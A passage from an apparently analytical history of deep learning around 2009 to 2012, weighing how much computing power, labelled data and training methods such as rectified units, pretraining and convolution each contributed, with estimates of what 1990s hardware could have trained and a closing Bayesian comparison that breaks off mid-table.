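| Rectified, pretraining | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found that pretraining did nothing for rectified networks on the two larger datasets, NISTP and NORB. They describe the overall improvement as almost none, which slightly understates it, since pretraining removed 23 of 143 errors on MNIST. They had worried that the flat half of the function would block the error signal, so they also tried the smooth curve log(1 + e^x). Without pretraining, it did worse than the rectifier on all four benchmarks. They guessed that the signal gets through as long as some units in each layer are on, even though around 70 to 80% of the outputs were exactly zero.

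Pretraining still helped when labels were scarce. Glorot and colleagues predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews using 10,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled reviews. With three hidden layers, the typical error was 0.746 stars with pretraining and at least 0.833 without it. Paine's group later found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Pretraining had compensated for both poor training methods and a lack of labelled data, and rectified units solved only the first problem.

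IDSIA used none of the three remedies as published. It trained networks of tanh units with plain gradient descent, and they still set records. So researchers in 2010 did not have to wait for these methods, at least for digits and road signs. The methods reduced the computation needed for training.

### Hinton's diagnosis

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, DBNs and rectified units, explained backpropagation's earlier failures in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on the method by the late 1990s. Hinton blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. The networks were also too small, and they usually started with such small weights that the gradients died away. He called this "a practical limitation not a theoretical one".

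The lecture describes a bet from 1995 in which both sides were wrong. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked so well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of SVMs, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Hinton later gave four reasons why neural networks had not worked earlier, which are reproduced in a University of Waterloo lecture: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had set the starting weights "in a stupid way", and they had used the wrong kind of nonlinearity, meaning the squeezing function. By May 2016, *Why didn't neural networks work back in 1986* (Negruseri, 2016) had recommended a talk by Hinton on these problems.

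Between the two versions, the claimed shortage of data grew about tenfold and the claimed shortage of computing power about a thousandfold. Neither lecture includes a calculation, and whether a computer is too slow depends on the task. A machine fast enough for digits in 2010 was still far too slow for a million photographs. The size of the supposed shortfall also affects how much of the progress can be credited to graphics cards. On a logarithmic scale, a card ten times as fast as a good program on an ordinary processor closed a third of the gap if computers had been a thousand times too slow, but only a sixth if they had been a million times too slow, with ordinary progress in chips needed to close the rest.

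In his Turing Award lecture, transcribed as *Hinton, Turing Award 2018 Final Nail in The Coffin*, Hinton listed pretraining, rectified units and dropout (switching off random units during training to prevent overfitting) among the causes of progress, but called the increase in compute "the deciding factor". He also gave much of the credit to the people who collected big datasets. His slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* list "a few technical tricks" alongside a lot of data and a lot of compute. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) likewise call graphics cards and large datasets key enablers, but add that rectified units made it easy to train deep networks without pretraining.

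Hinton's lists are based on memory rather than measurement. They still carry some weight, because the tricks were largely his and his colleagues' own work and he had every reason to rate them higher. But the lists leave the main question open, because four obstacles were removed at once and we can't tell what would have happened if only one had been.

### One wide layer on CIFAR-10

In 2010 a group at Stanford and Michigan tried to find out how much depth and clever training contributed by leaving both out. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used a method with no backpropagation and only one layer of learned features:

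1. Cut random patches of 6 by 6 pixels from the training images, even out their brightness and contrast, and remove the correlations between neighbouring pixels, a step known as whitening.
2. Sort the patches into K groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each patch to the nearest of K centres and then moves each centre to the average of its patches.
3. Compare the patch at every position of an image with all K centres, and turn the distances into features.
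4. Add up each feature over each quarter of the image, and give the resulting 4K numbers to a linear SVM.

If z_k is the distance from a patch to centre k and μ is the average distance to all the centres, then feature k is

f_k = max(0, μ − z_k)

With three centres at distances 2, 4 and 6, for example, the average distance is 4 and the features are 2, 0 and 0. Centres farther away than average get a value of zero, so about half of the features are zero. The formula closely resembles a rectified linear unit.

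With 4,000 features, this classified 79.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, more than any earlier published method. A blog post on the workshop version of the work, *NIPS 2010* (2010), lists the competition:

| Method | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| k-means, nearest centre only | 68.6% |
| Sparse RBM, one layer | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 73.4% |
| k-means with the formula above, 1,600 features | 77.9% |
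| Convolutional DBN | 78.9% |
| k-means with the formula above, 4,000 features | 79.6% |

The post called the work a "Deep Learning Killer" and reported that Honglak Lee, one of the three researchers, agreed that it was a blow to the field. The method had a 2.8% error rate on the plain version of NORB, the same as Uetz and Behnke's network.

Coates and colleagues also varied one thing at a time in their experiments. Accuracy rose with every learning algorithm they tried when they used more features, and also when they examined every position instead of skipping some. They concluded that these choices could matter more than the learning algorithm or the depth of the network. They also noted that researchers often set the size of a network by what their computers could handle, so a sophisticated algorithm may have performed worse only because it was too slow to run with enough features. On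 this view, computing power had limited the results even in comparisons that seemed to be about methods.

Yet the record needed little compute. With 4,000 centres, 729 positions and 108 numbers per colour patch, an image takes about 315 million multiplications. All 50,000 training images take about 31 trillion multiplications and additions, and the program goes through them once instead of hundreds of times. This would take about 12 minutes on a Core i7-920 at half its peak speed, or four and a half hours with a slow program, not counting k-means and the final classifier. IDSIA's CNNs matched the record later in 2011, but only with shifted images. A method that could run on an ordinary computer thus competed with deep networks on four of the fastest graphics cards.

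This does not show that size matters more than depth. As one commenter on the blog post pointed out, a network that does well with one layer might do better with several. Coates and Ng soon confirmed this in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, where they reached 82.0% by stacking layers of simple features. The number of weights in such a stack can grow with the square of the number of features, so they had to choose which features fed into which. Speech recognition gives even stronger evidence for depth, because on Switchboard adding layers had helped far more than widening a single layer.

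The k-means system also had more structure than a plain shallow network. It had the two main ingredients of a CNN, applying the same features at every position and pooling the results, and lacked only further layers and training with labels. Wide layers with this structure did well on 32-by-32-pixel images, where a 6-by-6 patch already covers a fair part of the object. According to *NIPS 2010*, Lee responded that deep learning should move to larger images and harder datasets.

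### Support vector machines on graphics cards

Support vector machines (SVMs) could also use the new hardware. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008), in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, trained SVMs 9 to 35 times as fast on a graphics card as the standard program LIBSVM did on an ordinary processor. Classifying new examples with the trained SVM was 81 to 138 times as fast. Compared with the group's own processor program, though, classification was only 5 to 24 times as fast, so weak baselines inflated the speed-ups of SVMs too.

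These speed-ups are about the same as those researchers reported for neural networks, and Catanzaro's group published a year before Raina's. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain why SVMs fell behind. The two methods differ in what they can do with the extra speed.

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel compares training examples with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples. If training time grows at the same rate, a 20-fold speed-up allows about 4.5 times as many examples. A network's training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the same speed-up allows 20 times as many. IDSIA trained its largest MLP on about 160 million deformed digits in 114.5 hours. Comparing every pair of those images once would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, or nearly two years at the speed Intel measured for matrix multiplication on the same model of card.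 A researcher could greatly reduce this number by deforming only the images near the boundary between two classes, which are the ones an SVM depends on, but a network can be trained on the full set without this shortcut.

SVMs were attractive in the 1990s because training was guaranteed to find the single best solution for a given dataset and settings. That guarantee also meant they had less to gain from faster machines, because more training time is useless once an SVM has found that solution. Extra compute then helps only through more data, better features or a wider search for settings.

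Part of this argument is theoretical, since no one seems to have put as much effort into running an SVM on a graphics card as IDSIA put into its CNNs. The existing comparisons favour the networks. When both were trained on the same 100,000 Shapeset images, the SVM's error rate was nine percentage points higher. In speech, the Gaussian systems could already spread their training over hundreds of servers, yet they still did worse than the networks on 2,000 hours of recordings. The k-means system, however, suggests that some shallow methods had plenty to gain from more computing power. Computing its features is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics cards did best, and adding more features kept improving the results.

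### How compute produces better methods

Faster training lets a researcher try more designs, and the best of many designs is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose each design's error is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, the best of 5 designs will have an error 2.3 points lower than a typical design, and the best of 100 will have an error 5.0 points lower. A machine 20 times as fast can train 100 designs in the time the slower one trains 5, so it lowers the best error by a further 2.7 points on average, even though each run uses the same amount of arithmetic.

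When the researcher publishes the winning design, it counts as an advance in method, and anyone can repeat it with one run. Its training time doesn't include the 99 failed runs. Someone who compared the published runs would find no change in compute and would credit the whole improvement to ideas.

Much of the work of 2009 to 2011 fits this description. The IDSIA group's 250 runs on NORB, which revealed the value of a contrast filter, would have taken years with its CPU program. Jasper Snoek improved Krizhevsky's CNN purely by searching for better settings. Coates and colleagues found it impractical to tune their autoencoders and RBMs separately for every experiment, and they say a major advantage of k-means is that it has nothing to tune apart from the size and layout of the features. Toronto's work on rectified units and related methods also fits. Hinton's *How to learn an object recognition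 system with millions of parameters* describes systems by Nair, Krizhevsky and Ranzato that learned about 100 million parameters "in a few GPU days".

Some advances depended less on search. Glorot and Bengio's formula for the starting weights takes a page of algebra, and someone could have written it down in 1986. But they looked for it because they had watched deep networks fail during runs of millions of updates, and probably few people would have sat through such runs on the computers of 1986.

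Training methods also affect how much researchers can do with a given amount of computing power. Rectified units shorten training, which frees time for larger networks and more experiments. Software like *cuda-convnet*, which is also part of the method, turns a card's theoretical speed into actual speed. Dividing credit for a single result between computing power and methods is therefore partly a matter of convention.

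### Later estimates of the shares

Economists of AI have since tried to measure how much compute, data and training methods each contributed to progress, usually by converting better methods into the compute they save. A new method that reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the arithmetic counts as a tenfold gain.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained later networks and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of the network that won the ImageNet photograph contest in 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Falling hardware costs at the pace of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The measurement is direct and easy to repeat, but it covers only one level of accuracy, so it leaves out any advantage a method has in reaching accuracies that the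 2012 network could not.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to many published ImageNet results, with separate terms for compute, data and better algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months) and contributed about as much to progress as more compute did. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time gives a gain of about 650-fold, but the ends of the interval give gains of about 2 million-fold and 10-fold.

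To divide the credit, they used Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have been added. In the invented example of a network that needs both more data and more compute to improve, compute adds three percentage points if it comes second and nothing if it comes first. Compute and data therefore each have a Shapley value of 1.5 points. This method divides the credit fairly, but it does not show what would have happened if either input had been missing.

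A later study of language models suggests that such figures depend on the amount of compute used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one by one from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they assessed from published work, added less than another tenfold. They attributed most of the remaining gain to the switch from LSTM networks to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, and by extrapolating to large models they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

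A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of (C/C₀)^0.25, where C is the compute used and C₀ is the level at which the old and new designs are equally good. At C₀ the new design saves nothing. With 10,000 times as much compute it saves a factor of 10, and with 100 million times as much, a factor of 100. Researchers would therefore reject the design if they tested it on a small machine but consider it a breakthrough if they tested it on a large one. Because the gain depends on the design and the scale together, it can't be divided into a part due to each.

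None of these estimates can be applied to the years 2009 to 2011. They start in 2012 and are based on ImageNet photographs or text, and a halving time measured during rapid investment may not hold for the few small groups working earlier. Gundlach's result also makes it risky to apply a gain measured on large networks to networks that trained for a few hours on a single graphics card.

The same conversion does work for a few results from the period. On MNIST, convolution was equivalent to about 40 times more computing power, the ratio of the arithmetic in IDSIA's largest MLP to that in Simard's CNN. Rectified units were equivalent to about 6 times more on CIFAR-10, judging by Krizhevsky's training times. A graphics card was roughly 4 to 10 times as fast as a well-programmed processor of the same age, and up to 110 times as fast as the programs some researchers had. If the card is compared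 with a well-programmed processor, convolution, a method from the 1980s, gave the largest gain of the three.

Even this comparison holds only for digits. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks from Montreal never got below 49% error, while IDSIA's CNNs reached 20%. Nobody has reported whether a plain MLP could close that gap with the same 50,000 images, or how much compute it would need, so the value of convolution on photographs can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

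## Whether the same networks could have been trained in the 1990s

IDSIA's record MLP would have taken about ten years to train on an ordinary computer of the late 1990s. But some laboratories could already do that much arithmetic. Around 1999, a group of speech researchers used purpose-built hardware to train a network in 21 days, with about half as many weight updates. Their finished system still made about 30% more errors than the best rival system.

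### Ten years on one core

Cireşan and colleagues measured their graphics card at 40 times the speed of the processor in the same computer, and estimated that the processor cores of the late 1990s had been at least 20 times slower than those of 2010. For the best network, this gives

114.5 hours × 40 × 20 = 91,600 hours ≈ 10.5 years

| Result on MNIST | Graphics card | Processor, 2010 | One core, late 1990s |
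|---|---|---|---|
| Error below 1% | under 2 hours | 3 days | 2 months |
| Network 1, 0.49% | 23.4 hours | 39 days | 2.1 years |
| Network 2, 0.46% | 44.2 hours | 74 days | 4.0 years |
| Network 3, 0.41% | 66.7 hours | 111 days | 6.1 years |
| Network 4, 0.35% | 114.5 hours | 191 days | 10.5 years |

Training network 4 on one such core was impractical. A run started in 1998 would have finished in 2008, when a new processor could have done the whole job in less than a year. Spending two years on network 1 is conceivable, but only for someone who already knew that the settings were right. An error below 1% was achievable, though slowly, and would have been a notable result because the plain MLPs of 1998 had much higher error rates.

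*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes an MLP with hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 units. It had about 940,000 weights, 70% as many as network 1, but got 2.95% of the test digits wrong, or 2.45% when trained with distorted images. A shortage of weights therefore explains little of the gap to network 1's 0.49%. The 1998 MLPs lacked training time and elastic deformation. LeCun's group trained its networks for only 10 to 20 passes, while network 1 had time for about 3,000. The group's distortions moved, scaled and slanted the digits without bending them, and nobody had yet tried elastic deformation on MNIST.

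In 2003, Simard's group cited an error of 1.6% for a 1998 MLP with 1,000 hidden units and affine deformation. LeCun and colleagues give 3.8% for that network and 1.6% for one with 300 hidden units, trained on digits that a program had first straightened. Simard's group may have confused the two. If so, longer training and the new error measure had helped more than the group thought.

The ten-year estimate also depends on IDSIA's slow processor code. The estimate implies that a late-1990s core made about 6 million weight updates a second. In *SPERT-II* (1995), Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues timed carefully optimised online training of a large speech network on two workstations. A mid-range Sun made 4.18 million updates a second and a high-end IBM made 17.2 million. At the IBM's speed, network 4 would have taken about three and a half years to train and network 1 about six months.

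### Sixty thousand times faster since 1991

In 2012 Cireşan and colleagues wrote that computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s. In a footnote they named two chips, a 33 MHz Intel 486 from 1991 and a 3.46 GHz Core i7-990X from 2011, but no benchmark.

Their figure matches a comparison of peak speeds. The newer chip's clock is 105 times as fast. It has six cores, each of which can do eight operations per clock cycle, while the 486 needed roughly 12 cycles for one floating-point addition or multiplication:

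105 × 6 × 8 × 12 ≈ 60,000

A program like IDSIA's, which probably ran on one core and handled one number at a time, gains at most about 2,500-fold.

Cireşan and colleagues add that a graphics card gives a further speedup of 50 to 100 times "over serial code". Multiplying this by 2,500 gives a total gain of 125,000 to 250,000. Using 60,000 instead would count the extra cores twice. On a logarithmic scale, the card accounts for about a third of the total gain and twenty years of ordinary progress for the rest.

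An ordinary computer of the early 1990s clearly could not have trained these networks in a practical amount of time. At one operation every 12 cycles, a 486 would have needed about 135 years to train network 4 and 19 years to train network 1.

### 10^16 operations on a supercomputer

Training Network 4 involved processing about 160 million images, or about 2 × 10^15 weight updates. At six operations per update, the total is about 1.2 × 10^16 operations. The fastest supercomputers of the late 1990s had peak speeds above a trillion operations a second, and at that rate the training would have taken about three hours.

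They would have come nowhere near that peak with online training, because each update has to finish before the next image can start. One image takes 73 million operations, or 73 microseconds at a trillion a second. Suppose that the machine spreads the network over 4,096 processors and that a message takes 20 microseconds. The processors have to combine their results about a dozen times per image, once for each layer on the way up and again on the way down. Combining numbers from 4,096 processors in pairs takes 12 rounds of messages. Communication therefore takes

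12 × 12 × 20 microseconds ≈ 2.9 milliseconds

per image, 40 times as long as the arithmetic. Under these assumptions the whole run takes five and a half days, slightly longer than on IDSIA's graphics card. The machine would be running at about 2.5% of its peak, and few owners of such a computer would have given it up for most of a week to read digits.

Researchers who used parallel machines usually changed the algorithm. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) describes moving the training of speech networks from a machine that needed about a week per run to GF11, an experimental IBM computer with 566 processors and a peak of 11.4 billion operations a second. Each processor kept its own copy of the network and worked on its own examples. The processors then added up their proposed weight changes and applied the total,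 a method called pooled update.

GF11 handled 900 million connections a second with 356 processors working, counting the forward and backward passes together. At that rate, the arithmetic for network 4 would have taken about 25 days in 1989. But each processor could store only about half a million numbers, so not even network 1 would have fitted.

Pooling also gives far fewer updates. Pooling all 60,000 MNIST digits produces one update per pass, instead of the 60,000 that online training produces. Witbrock and Zagha point out that online training needs ten passes on NETtalk, a benchmark for turning written English into speech sounds, and that ten pooled updates were unlikely to do as well. They could have updated each time every processor had handled one example, which would give about 106 updates per pass through MNIST. Online training was not always better, however. Witbrock had found that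 it got stuck on some recurrent speech networks while pooled training did not. By 2011 speech researchers were training deep networks well with batches of a few hundred examples, so how best to use a parallel machine was partly a question of method.

By 2000 a single laboratory could afford the arithmetic. Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards (2000), in *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, linked ordinary Pentium III computers into a cluster that cost $150,913. They trained an MLP to read printed Japanese characters, doing 31.2 × 10^15 operations in 57 hours, over two and a half times as many as network 4 needed. Because communication was slow, they updated the weights only after a full pass through the training set. The training therefore included a few hundred updates at most, and the network still got 33% of the characters wrong. An affordable computer could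 do 10^16 operations ten years before IDSIA's record, but it could not update the weights after each example, as online training requires.

### Chips and boards for neural networks

Some groups built hardware for neural networks instead. Chips based on the forerunners of LeNet-5, the CNN that LeCun's group at Bell Labs described in 1998, could read more than 1,000 characters a second, though this was the speed of running a network that had already been trained. LeCun and colleagues judged that ordinary computers improved so fast that they made such chips "quickly obsolete".

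The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley built hardware for training neural networks. Its researchers first considered a highly specialised chip, but their algorithms kept changing, so they designed a processor that ordinary programs could use and put it on a board, SPERT-II, that plugged into a Sun workstation. The processor ran at 40 MHz and had eight units that multiplied and added in parallel. It stored each weight in 16 bits instead of the usual 32 to save space on the chip.

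All of ICSI's training was online. The parallel units sat on one chip next to one memory, much as in a graphics card, so they did not have to wait for messages. On the large speech network, the board made 78.7 million updates a second, almost 19 times as many as the Sun and 4.6 times as many as the IBM. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues had reached 40 million on a Connection Machine with some 64,000 processors.

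At the board's speed, network 1 would have trained in about 40 days. Its weights would have taken up 2.7 MB of the board's 8 MB of memory, but network 4 would not have fit, because it needed 24 MB. Deforming the digits for every epoch would have taken a late-1990s core about 70 days, though several computers could have shared that work. The 16-bit weights are a bigger concern because they might have been too coarse for IDSIA's smallest updates. If the weights range from −4 to 4, the smallest possible change is about 0.0001, and IDSIA let its learning rate fall to a millionth. ICSI had found 16 bits precise enough for its speech networks, but nobody tested this with IDSIA's training method. With those reservations, an MLP with an error near 0.5% was feasible in 1995 for a laboratory with such a board.

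### LeNet-5 in three days

LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on a single 200 MHz processor. It got 0.95% of the MNIST test digits wrong, or 0.8% when trained with distorted images. The distortions did not lengthen the training, because the network was still trained on 1.2 million images in all. The network needed about 400,000 multiplications per digit, so the run took about 3 × 10^12 operations, roughly 1/4,000 of what network 4 used.

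Doing that many operations in two or three days means doing 11 to 17 million a second, or one every 12 to 18 clock cycles. The CNN that Simard's group trained in 2003 needed 0.3 million multiplications per digit. Even at this slow rate, the 1998 machine could have trained it in four to seven weeks, assuming 500 passes through 50,000 images. That CNN had an error of 0.4%, so a single processor in 1998 could have come close to the 2010 record of 0.35% if someone had thought of elastic deformation and a simpler CNN.

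Computing power had limited LeCun's group earlier. They write that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, and "was therefore not even considered". By 1998 they had a larger CNN, but other methods also worked well. SVMs misclassified between 0.8% and 1.4% of the same digits without any built-in knowledge of images, though they needed more memory and computation. These results gave no reason to expect that neural networks would soon outperform their rivals.

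### Bigger networks and more speech

ICSI's boards made it possible to measure the benefit of extra computing power. In *Size matters* (1999), Ellis and Morgan studied how a speech recogniser's errors depended on training time, network size and the amount of training speech. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes the experiment, which trained networks of four sizes, from 500 to 4,000 hidden units, on each of four training sets, from 9.25 to 74 hours of news broadcasts. Increasing network size and training data together gave significant gains over the whole range. Doubling both takes four times the computation, so the largest combination took 64 times as much as the smallest.

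The group then doubled both again. A network with 8,000 hidden units and 2.5 million weights trained on 142 hours of speech for 21 days, making about 10^15 updates, half as many as IDSIA's network 4 and nearly four times as many as network 1. Combined with a recurrent network, it got 25.4% of the words wrong, against 27.2% for the best network half its size. Better training labels account for part of that improvement.

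The complete system still lost to Gaussian systems, which may be why these results did not persuade people that neural networks needed more computing power. Robinson and colleagues blame much of the gap on the system's inability to adapt to individual speakers, which Gaussian systems did easily. The network's design also limited it, with a single hidden layer and 54 outputs that stood for speech sounds without regard to their neighbours. Robinson and colleagues had found by experiment that networks worked best with few outputs. In 2011 Dahl and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with context-dependent outputs bringing the largest gain in their voice search experiments.

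Dahl's group first beat the Gaussian systems with a one-layer network of about 2.4 million weights. Twelve passes through its 24 hours of speech would take about 2.5 × 10^14 updates, a quarter as many as in ICSI's 21-day run. ICSI therefore had enough computing power in 1999 to train a similar network in about a week, but its researchers lacked the right outputs for it.

By contrast, the larger speech networks' gains from depth on Switchboard could not have been achieved in the 1990s, even by a laboratory with its own chips. A single pass through the 309 hours of recordings with 45 million weights takes about 5 × 10^15 weight updates, five times as many as ICSI's whole run. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* describes modern systems as quite similar to the older ones, but with more computing power, more training data and better optimisation.

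### A 1989 network retrained in 2022

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set out to give an old network new methods. He rebuilt the CNN that LeCun's group had trained on handwritten postcodes in 1989, which has 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original training run took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's took about 90 seconds on a laptop processor, which is roughly 3,000 times faster. A modern graphics card was slower than the laptop, probably because the network is tiny and training updates its weights after every image.

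The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size. His copy of the 1989 network got 4.09% of 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 5.0% for the original. He then added later methods one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy as the error measure | 23 | 4.38% |
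| A modern optimiser, AdamW | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |

The new methods removed 50 of the 82 errors without new labelled images or a larger network. The last version trained for three and a half times as many passes, which would have lengthened training in 1989 from three days to more than ten. That was still feasible. With the number of passes fixed at 23, the error fell only from 4.09% to 3.59%. Training the original version for longer did not help much by itself either, and the extra passes became useful only once the shifted images gave the network something new to learn from.

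Enlarging the training set to 50,000 images also reduced the error, to 2.74% with the old methods and 1.25% with the new ones. Karpathy presents the larger dataset as a simple way to have improved the 1989 system. But the run with the old methods made 100 passes through the data, processing about 30 times as many images as the original run, so it would have taken the Sun workstation three months.

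Karpathy also knew which methods to try. A search of a hundred runs would have taken most of a year in 1989 but takes two and a half hours on his laptop. After these changes he ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would have required a larger network and a bigger computer.

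## How the results were read before ImageNet 2012 and what followed

By the end of 2011 neural networks had won contests in reading handwriting and traffic signs, but most computer vision researchers still designed their features by hand. The results were good evidence that large networks could recognise small, cropped images, but much weaker evidence that they could recognise ordinary photographs. Nobody had yet entered a deep network in ImageNet, the main contest for recognising ordinary photographs. A group from Toronto entered one in 2012 and won by more than ten percentage points.

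### Hardware, unlabelled data or hand-designed features

In February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA wrote that deep CNNs show their full potential only when they are big, that training them took "weeks, months, even years" on ordinary processors, and that graphics cards had solved this problem. They also wrote that using several processors could not help. That is too strong as a general claim, since Quoc Le trained a network on a thousand machines the same year.

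Groups in Toronto, Montreal and Stanford used graphics cards too, but much of their work aimed at learning from unlabelled data. Unlabelled images were attractive because they contain far more information than labels do and cost almost nothing to collect. A label that picks out one of ten digits carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so all 60,000 MNIST labels carry about 200,000 bits, while IDSIA's largest MLP had 12 million weights. IDSIA had made up for the shortage of labelled data by deforming its digit images to create more training examples.

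Researchers who trained networks on unlabelled data and those who used labels both favoured larger networks. In 2013 Coates and colleagues cited Raina's DBNs, IDSIA's CNNs and Stanford's single-layer networks among the successes that had encouraged researchers to build larger models, and then trained their own huge networks on unlabelled images. By then IDSIA's approach, ordinary backpropagation with labels, was doing better in contests. Schmidhuber pointed out in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* that most of the successful deep networks in contests since 2009 had used it. His exceptions were two contests in 2011 on transfer learning, which means using what a program learned on one task to help with another.

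Most vision researchers belonged to neither camp. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. That objection wasn't about accuracy, so winning a contest could not have answered it. This is a single case recalled by the side that won, but the entries to the ImageNet contest are independent evidence of what most of the field was doing.

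### ImageNet in 2010 and 2011

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, began building ImageNet in 2006 as a set of images covering every English noun. Her team collected pictures from the internet and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. The annual ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, used 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 150,000 test images. It had roughly 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the images were much larger.

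A program could make five guesses for each image, because a photograph often contains several objects and only one of them is the official answer. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) defines the resulting top-5 error as

error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d_ij

where N is the number of test images, and d_ij is 0 if guess j for image i is right and 1 if it is wrong. A single right guess is enough. Guessing at random would give an error of 99.5%.

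| Year | Team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | Two kinds of hand-designed features, recoded and passed to an SVM | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Xerox | Fisher vectors and a linear SVM | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Compressed high-dimensional features of the same family and linear SVMs | 25.8% |
| 2011 | Amsterdam | Not described for this task | 31.0% |

A Fisher vector summarises how the local features of one image differ from those of a typical image. The 2010 winner learned part of its representation from data, but it started from features that people had designed. The other nine teams that year had error rates from 44.6% to 78.7%.

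According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody submitted a deep learning model in either year. Vision researchers did have graphics cards. In 2011 the University of Amsterdam trained an SVM on one and won the separate task of locating objects. The best classifier's error had also just fallen by more than two points in a year, so researchers working on hand-designed features had no obvious reason to stop.

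### Objections at the end of 2011

A careful sceptic could have objected that the pictures were small. IDSIA's signs were 48 pixels across and its CIFAR-10 photographs 32, and both were already cropped around the object. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 28 times as many pixels as one of those signs. The reply is that a CNN needs more arithmetic to process a larger picture, but not more filter weights. If that is right, the obstacle to using larger pictures was computing power, but in 2011 this was still only a prediction. IDSIA didn't win a contest on finding signs of cancer in large medical images until September 2012.

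Traffic signs are also flat and rigid, and people designed them to be easy to tell apart. Handwriting is neither rigid nor designed for machines, and IDSIA had won on 3,755 classes of it. But this objection was still a good one at the end of 2011, because the evidence for animals, which bend and turn, was poor. The 2011 network's CIFAR-10 record was less than a percentage point better than the result of a method with a single layer of features. The much better committee of February 2012 almost never confused animals with manufactured objects, apart from birds with planes, but it often confused one animal with another.

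MNIST digits were an easy benchmark by 2010. A CNN had reached 0.4% error on them in 2003, which left hardly any room to show an advantage. IDSIA addressed this by applying its MNIST committee, with the same architecture and preprocessing, to NIST SD 19, a larger collection of handwritten characters.

| Task | IDSIA committee | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.77% | 1.88% |
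| Capital letters | 1.83% | 6.44% |
| Small letters | 7.47% | 13.27% |
| Capital and small letters together | 21.01% | 30.91% |

These gaps are far larger than four digits in 10,000. The last row is high partly because nobody can reliably tell a capital O from a small one without context. However, the earlier methods may not have had comparable computing power, and the table appeared a few weeks too late for an observer at the end of 2011 to have seen it.

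Critics could fairly complain that the margins elsewhere were narrow. The networks of 2010 and 2011 had tied with or barely beaten the best earlier results on MNIST, NORB and CIFAR-10, and the online stage of the sign contest was nearly a tie. Several narrow wins are more convincing than one, but laboratories tend to publish on the benchmarks where they do well. The wide margins are better evidence, as in the final of the sign contest and on Switchboard, where a deep network made about a third fewer errors.

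Both contest wins in image recognition in 2011 came from Cireşan's laboratory, which might have been skilled enough to win with any method. But other groups also succeeded with neural networks. The second-best program in the sign contest was also a CNN, from New York, and the speech results came from Toronto and Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues report that the CNNs that won the Chinese character tasks in 2013 came from Fujitsu and the University of Warwick. Skill clearly mattered, though, since another team's CNNs in the sign contest did worse than the organisers' simple baseline.

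### How far the evidence should have moved an observer

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine all this. An observer starts with odds between two explanations and multiplies them by how much more probable the results are under one than under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(results | compute) / P(results | limit)

Here "compute" is the view that neural networks could beat other methods once they had enough computing power, and "limit" is the view that they could not, however much they had. Either view can be about small images or about ordinary photographs of many kinds of object. Someone who held the limit view about small images would have to attribute the networks' records to luck, weak rivals or unusually good tuning, while someone who held it only about ordinary photographs could accept that networks do well on small images.

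All the probabilities below are illustrative. Each one assumes that the results in the rows above it have already happened.

| Result | Compute | Limit on small images | Limit on general vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2010 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| NORB and CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
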